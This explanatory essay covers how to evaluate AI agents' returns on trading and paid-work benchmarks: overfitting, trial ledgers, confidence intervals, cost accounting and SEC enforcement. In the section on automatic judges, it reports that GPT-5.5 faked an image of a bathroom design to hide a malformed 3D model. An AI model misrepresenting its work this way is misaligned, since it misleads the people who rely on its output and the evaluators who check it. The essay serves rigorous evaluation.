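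Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. On SWE-bench Verified, this seems to be a smaller problem than tests that are too lenient. METR had maintainers review fixes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one of them.

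A language model used as a judge can also misjudge agents it wasn't calibrated on. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge for the RLI and set its pass threshold so that its pass rate on four earlier agents matched that of human evaluators, about 3%. On new models, its pass rates were far too high.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier agents, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
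| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

This is the same pattern as an overfitted backtest. Newer models may also produce work that looks better than it is. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, while its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice. The automatic judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them but not for estimating savings.

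Some newer benchmarks are designed to measure usable work directly. FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis also runs, grades 132 coding tasks on whether a maintainer would accept the change. Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey gives no credit to a document that contains a material fabrication, even if it meets every other requirement.

### Where finance's tools don't fit

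The Sharpe ratio and the deflated Sharpe ratio are calculated from a series of returns over time. A work benchmark produces a list of passes and failures, so a confidence interval for a proportion is the natural tool. Fable 5's 15.8% on the RLI is 38 projects out of 240, which gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 21%.

The best way to compare two agents that attempt the same projects is to count the projects that only one of them completed. Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20. Even if they completed none of the same projects, a split that uneven would happen by luck less than 3% of the time, and any overlap would make the evidence stronger. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 was only five projects, which could easily be luck. Picking the top model from a long list still inflates its score, as picking the top trading strategy does.

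Tasks also differ from each other much more than trading days do. The average task in GDPval's public set is worth $398, with a standard deviation of $599, so a few expensive tasks dominate any dollar total. The effective number of tasks is roughly the actual number divided by 3.3, which is 1 + (599 ÷ 398)². A dollar total over 220 tasks is therefore about as noisy as a simple pass rate over 67, so benchmarks that report dollars should be read alongside the plain pass rate.

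A confidence interval applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark. Evaluators can adapt the probability of backtest overfitting by splitting the tasks, instead of the days, into halves and checking whether the winner on one half also does well on the other. But if the benchmark has no tasks that involve talking to clients, no split will show how an agent handles them. Reporting results separately by type of work helps more, since an employer can then compare each type with its own breakeven rate. Long jobs may be the best ones to delegate. On the RLI, success rates didn't fall as projects got longer, and a higher price makes it easier to recover the cost of the agent and the review. On GDPval, however, win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours, so this probably depends on the kind of work.

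The biggest difference from trading is that skill is much easier to detect. Confirming that a trading strategy is good can take decades. Distinguishing an agent that passes 60% of tasks from one that passes 50%, with 80% power, takes about 385 tasks per agent, which a developer can run in a day. Confirming a two-point difference would still take nearly 10,000 tasks per agent.

A simulated business produces a balance that changes over time, like a trading account, but the developer can rerun the same year with different random events, which a trader cannot do. Five runs are enough for a rough average but too few to estimate well how often an agent goes bankrupt. An agent that goes bankrupt in one simulated year out of ten would have no bankruptcies in five runs 59% of the time.

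## What benchmarks of agent returns should adopt

Most problems with benchmarks of agent returns have known remedies. For example, simulating more years would catch rare bankruptcies. Each of these nine rules addresses one problem.

| Rule | Problem it addresses | In paid-work benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic trial ledger | Developers report the best of many tries as if it were the only one | Same |
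| Hypothesis and analysis fixed in advance | Researchers change the question after seeing the answer | Same |
| Holdout used once | Repeated testing turns new data into old data | Same, with sealed jobs |
| Dated model, inputs and test window | The model or its data contain the future | Same, since some answers later appear online |
| Itemised costs with a breakeven | Trading costs can exceed the simulated profit | Count review and rework, and report the breakeven success rate |
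| Compute charged against stated capital | The model's bill can exceed a small account's profit | Charge it against the price of each job, including failed ones |
| Exposure and nulls | A rising market looks like skill | Nulls only, such as guessing among proposals |
| Several complete runs | One lucky run represents the agent | Same |
| Uncertainty intervals | Short records can't separate skill from luck | Same, with intervals for pass rates |

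Market exposure, market impact and capacity matter only in trading. The first four rules also apply, almost unchanged, to agents that do paid work, because a developer can tune an agent to a fixed set of freelance jobs as easily as to a year of market prices.

### Making the rules hard to get around

A trial ledger has to include every trial's full return series as well as the number of trials, because some corrections require the full series. Xu and colleagues would also record failed candidates, changes researchers made after looking at returns, and decisions to stop.

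The ledger should include the agent's instructions and search budget as well as its trials, because the number of trials alone can understate the risk of a false discovery. *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2018) describes a researcher with a list of 20 variables who finds that the first one works, stops, and reports a single test, which is accurate but misleading. If all 20 variables were worthless and the researcher would have continued until one passed at the 5% level, the chance of a false discovery was 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The same problem arises when a developer tells an agent to keep searching until a backtest is profitable.

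A holdout is a strong test of a single strategy, but anyone who searches thousands will find a few that do well in both the original data and the holdout by chance. Arnott and colleagues show this with rules that pick stocks by the letters in their ticker symbols. One rule, which buys companies whose third letter is S and bets against those whose third letter is U, worked on data from 1963 to 1988 and did even better from 1989 to 2015. Its alpha was nearly 6% a year, and it traded so little that costs hardly mattered.

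A trading rule can pass checks on costs and exposure and still be overfit. The warning signs are a large search and the lack of any reason for the rule to work. Arnott and colleagues therefore want researchers to state an economic reason before they test. They distrust reasons given after the test, because the opposite result might have led researchers to the opposite explanation.

Language models make this worse because they can produce a plausible reason for almost anything in seconds. *Agentic Trading* raises a similar concern about agents' explanations of their trades. It recommends that each explanation cite the order number and a digital fingerprint of the data behind the trade, both from a log that nobody can alter.

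Researchers could also write the plan afterwards and backdate it. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) published fingerprints of its plan and tasks, but notes that these don't prove the plan came first, because the files could have been rewritten. A benchmark operator can solve this by collecting the plan before releasing the test data. A researcher working alone can submit the plan to a public registry that records the date.

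Rankings can also depend on how a simulator fills orders. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) kept the agents, price paths and performance measure fixed and changed only the execution rules. The leaderboard often changed with two assets but was more stable with more. The paper recommends making execution rules part of a benchmark's specification and varying them before interpreting a small lead. An operator could publish the ranking at several cost levels and treat agents that swap places as tied.

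Xu and colleagues suggest calculating the effect of costs in two steps. The researcher first keeps the trades fixed and subtracts costs, which shows exactly how the gross return became the net return, and then reruns the agent with costs included, because an agent with less cash may trade differently.

### How the existing proposals compare

Researchers have already proposed several lists of this kind. The table compares four of them.

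| Item | Zhang | Xu and colleagues | Yao and Zheng | Arnott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plan fixed in advance | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model's training cutoff | Yes | Yes | Model version only | No |
| Choice of assets | Number only | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Trading costs | With breakeven | At several levels | Yes | Yes |
| Compute | No | Yes | No | No |
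| Comparison | Benchmark or matched null | Benchmark | No | No |
| Repeated runs | No | Yes | Seeds or retry policy | No |
| Correction for many trials | Yes | Correction or holdout | No | Yes |

Trading costs are the only item that all four cover fully. The most serious gap is that Yao and Zheng's nine-item checklist has no item for the number of trials, so a study could complete it and still report only the best of 500 prompts. Their checklist is about execution and reproducibility, though, and it is the only one of the four with an item on whether the code and prompts are public.

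Zhang's six lines are meant to let a reader judge a result in a minute. They are the easiest to adopt, but the reader has to trust each line. Xu and colleagues ask for the records behind each line, beginning with a dated statement of the claim and what it should be compared with. This is much more work for everyone, but it lets readers check the claim.

Arnott and colleagues wrote before language models could trade, so they don't mention training cutoffs, but they cover incentives, which the newer lists leave out. They want firms to reward good research instead of good results, and to expect most tests to fail. They also warn that research assistants may search until they find what their supervisor wants. An AI agent told to find a profitable strategy has much the same incentive.

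*The Alpha Illusion*, which reports a rerun of TradingAgents, proposes six reporting protocols, labelled P1 to P6. It calls them "the minimum bookkeeping", as quoted in harbourfrontquant's blog post *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?* They address three problems: model memory, missing trading costs, and short samples combined with many tests. Unlike the four lists in the table, this proposal requires more evidence for larger claims. The requirements increase from a historical backtest to a prototype, then to a claim that a system is ready for use, and finally to a claim that an agent can trade on its own. A student with a prototype therefore doesn't need a decade of data.

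The paper also recommends using language models only to extract information from text, while separate programs make the forecasts, manage risk and place orders. This may be good engineering advice, but a benchmark shouldn't require it, because one purpose of a benchmark is to find out whether agents that do all of these tasks can work.

Barton and colleagues grade their claims, marking each main finding about DXRG's agents as firm or provisional. They call a finding firm only if they registered the analysis in advance, calculated uncertainty by trading day, and found that the result held when they removed parts of the analysis or system.

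Arnott and colleagues defend protocols by pointing to pilots' checklists, which have helped make flying safer. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because pilots want to avoid a crash, while developers often benefit from an inflated return. A checklist helps honest researchers who might forget a step, but other developers will follow the rules only if the benchmark's operator enforces them.

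### The rules applied to one claim

Suppose a developer announces that an agent with a $20,000 account beat Treasury bills by 27 percentage points in one year, with 15% volatility and therefore a Sharpe ratio of 1.8. This claim would combine several of the problems above.

| Step | Excess return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | 27 points | 15% | 1.8 |
| After 5 points of trading costs | 22 points | 15% | 1.5 |
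| After 3 points of compute | 19 points | 15% | 1.3 |
| After 12 points of market exposure | 7 points | 10% | 0.7 |

The agent traded $100 a year for each dollar in the account, at a cost of 5 bp per dollar traded. Its model cost $600, or 3% of the account. Its beta was 0.8 in a year when the market beat Treasury bills by 15 points, so market exposure accounts for 12 points of its return. Removing the market's contribution also lowers the volatility to 10%.

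After compute and exposure, 12 points remain to cover trading costs, so the breakeven cost is 12 bp per dollar traded. That is a comfortable margin for a small account trading large companies. On a $200,000 account, the same $600 of compute would cost only 0.3 points, and the alpha would be almost 10 points instead of 7.

The standard error of the 7 points is about 10 points after one year, so the 95% interval runs from about −13 to +27.

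The ledger then shows that the developer tried eight prompts on each of five models and reported the best of the 40 combinations. If the trials were independent and none had any skill, the best would have an average Sharpe ratio of about 2.2. The agent's 0.7 is far below that, and its DSR is about 0.07. The announced 1.8 is also below it, although it would have passed the usual test if the developer had chosen this agent in advance. The 40 trials were probably not independent, so 2.2 is too high. But even with three independent trials, the average best would be about 0.85, still above 0.7.

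The agent could still be good, and a true alpha of 7 points a year would be outstanding. The developer could freeze the agent and start a new record, where the 40 earlier trials no longer count. If the Sharpe ratio stayed at 0.7, it would take about five and a half years to show with 95% confidence that the true ratio was above zero.

### Objections to stricter rules

Nobody can force developers to reveal the prompts they tried in private, and Xu and colleagues note that a log can't recover exploration that happened before it began. Testing frozen agents on data from after they were frozen avoids most of this problem. However many agents a developer tried on old data, a frozen agent with no skill will on average gain nothing over a fair benchmark next year. The relevant count is then the number of agents entered in that year's test, which the operator knows. Developers could still enter under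 several names, so the operator should check identities and publish every entry, including withdrawn ones.

Strict tests also reject agents with real but modest skill, especially over short records. After 40 independent trials over one year, an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would reach a DSR of 0.95 in only about one year out of 400. Arnott and colleagues recognise this trade-off and point out that rejecting every strategy would eliminate false discoveries. A benchmark operator doesn't have to accept or reject a strategy as an investor does, so it can publish the interval and the DSR, label the result provisional, and keep extending the record.

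Sealed data also goes stale, because newer models may have learned about the test period in training. An operator can add a new quarter of trading as it happens and score each model only on the quarters after its release. Models released at different times would then have records of different lengths, so readers could compare them fairly only over the quarters they share.

Sealed freelance jobs stay secret longer, but each run on a commercial model sends them to the company that operates the model. Replacing a quarter of the Remote Labor Index's projects every year would cost about $36,000 at the prices the freelancers charged. That would be a negligible expense for a large AI company but might be a significant one for a university group.

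Small teams can fairly complain about the time and money needed to follow the rules, although both vary a lot between rules. Teams can automate the ledger and write a plan in an afternoon, but repeated runs are more expensive. The model fees for FINSABER's main experiments were about $700, so five complete runs would have cost about $3,500.

Public tools such as *agent-backtest-lab* can help. It checks trading agents for look-ahead, models their trading costs and corrects for multiple testing. It passes its own 150 tests, but these don't show how well it would find leaks in an unfamiliar simulator. Counting trials also favours small teams, because a company that runs more trials has to show a better result. Over one year, the luck threshold is about 1.2 for five independent trials and 3.3 for 1,000.

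### What an operator can enforce

An operator who runs the simulator can enforce most of the rules directly. They can release news minute by minute, fill every order according to published rules, and run each agent several times themselves. They can also keep failed runs on the record, accept one entry per developer in each test window, and start each model's record on its release date.

The operator has to trust developers to report their private trials accurately, and model companies to do the same for training cutoffs. A company might also update a model without changing its name, so later results would come from a different agent. If a developer runs the model on their own hardware, the operator can't check the bill and should instead charge the agent the public price of similar computing. A paid-work benchmark also depends on its graders, so the operator should have two people independently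 grade some of the same work and publish how often they agree.

Readers have to trust the operator, which is harder when the operator also competes, as the company behind Quant-Arena does and Nof1 reportedly plans to. In those cases an outside organisation should hold the ledger and the sealed data.

### How finance enforces disclosure

Regulators can fine people for misleading claims. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) marketing rule for investment advisers, performance is hypothetical if none of the adviser's real portfolios achieved it, so backtests count as hypothetical. An adviser who advertises hypothetical performance must have policies to ensure that the advertised performance suits the audience's finances and goals, and must give readers enough information to understand the assumptions and risks.

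Advertised performance must also include a figure after fees. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *SEC Staff Issues Two New FAQs on Marketing Rule* (2026) explains that the adviser can deduct the actual fees or, under certain conditions, a model fee. According to Thomson Reuters, SEC examiners presume that a claim had no reasonable basis if the adviser can't produce evidence for it. Leaderboards could copy this by refusing to rank any agent without a trial ledger. The SEC's rule doesn't specifically require a trial count, however, so an adviser could disclose every assumption behind a backtest without mentioning the other backtests that failed.

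In August 2023, the SEC brought its first case under the amended rule, against Titan, an adviser that sells investment strategies through a mobile app. Titan had advertised "annualized" results as high as 2,700% for a crypto strategy. According to the SEC (2023), this figure assumed that the strategy's returns from its first three weeks would continue for a whole year, and the advertisements didn't disclose this. With compounding, a gain of about 21% every three weeks produces 2,700% a year. Titan paid an $850,000 penalty and $192,454 in disgorgement (repaid gains) and interest, without admitting or denying the findings.

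The SEC brought its first cases over false AI claims in March 2024, against two advisers. It found that Delphia didn't have the AI and machine-learning capabilities it advertised. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Carrier Management (2024) reports that Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, both without admitting guilt.

PLANADVISER reports that Global Predictions also claimed to have outperformed International Monetary Fund forecasts by 34%, but it didn't identify the forecast and couldn't substantiate the claim. The company had also shown hypothetical performance to a general audience on YouTube. A leaderboard that publicly posts simulated returns does something similar, though the rule applies only to advisers.

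Two later cases involved similar failures. The law firm Sidley (2025) describes an adviser that agreed in November 2024 to pay $250,000. It had advertised hypothetical performance on its public website without the required policies, and had used paid endorsements from athletes without the required disclosures. In December 2024, the SEC charged another adviser with making misleading claims about its strategies and showing returns before fees but not after fees. Private Equity Law Report's *Navigating Persistent Challenges and Ambiguities of the Marketing Rule* notes that most enforcement actions under the rule have involved hypothetical performance.

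The autumn 2026 cases are mostly allegations of outright fraud. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million in fake AI trading schemes. Romero's *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (2026) describes the alleged scheme behind most of those losses, in which two shell companies impersonated advisers from well-known firms and took $12.5 million from more than 300 people.

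On 29 October, the SEC sued two more entities that had raised over $130 million. *SEC alleges fake hedge fund forged seals to steal $130M* (Romero, 2026) reports that the entities forged SEC certificates, ran a sham AI trading platform and promised returns of 60% a month. At that rate, $1,000 would grow to about $281,000 in a year. Better benchmarks wouldn't stop schemes like these, because the trading records are invented.

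On 15 October 2026, the SEC approved a change by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, that loosens its rules to let brokers show customers projected and targeted returns. Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing*, reports that the final version dropped three explicit safeguards, and calls the change "half right and half sloppy". The lawyers Bartmann, Grossetti and colleagues explained that the proposal would cover funds, individual securities and whole investment strategies, and would bring brokers closer to the SEC's framework for advisers. A securities lawyer warned Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, that the two sets of rules still differ.

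These rules apply to advisers and brokers. They generally do not cover a researcher who posts a backtest or a startup that runs a leaderboard without selling investment advice, although laws against fraud still apply. For most published agent returns, disclosure therefore depends on benchmark operators and on the journals and conferences that accept the papers.
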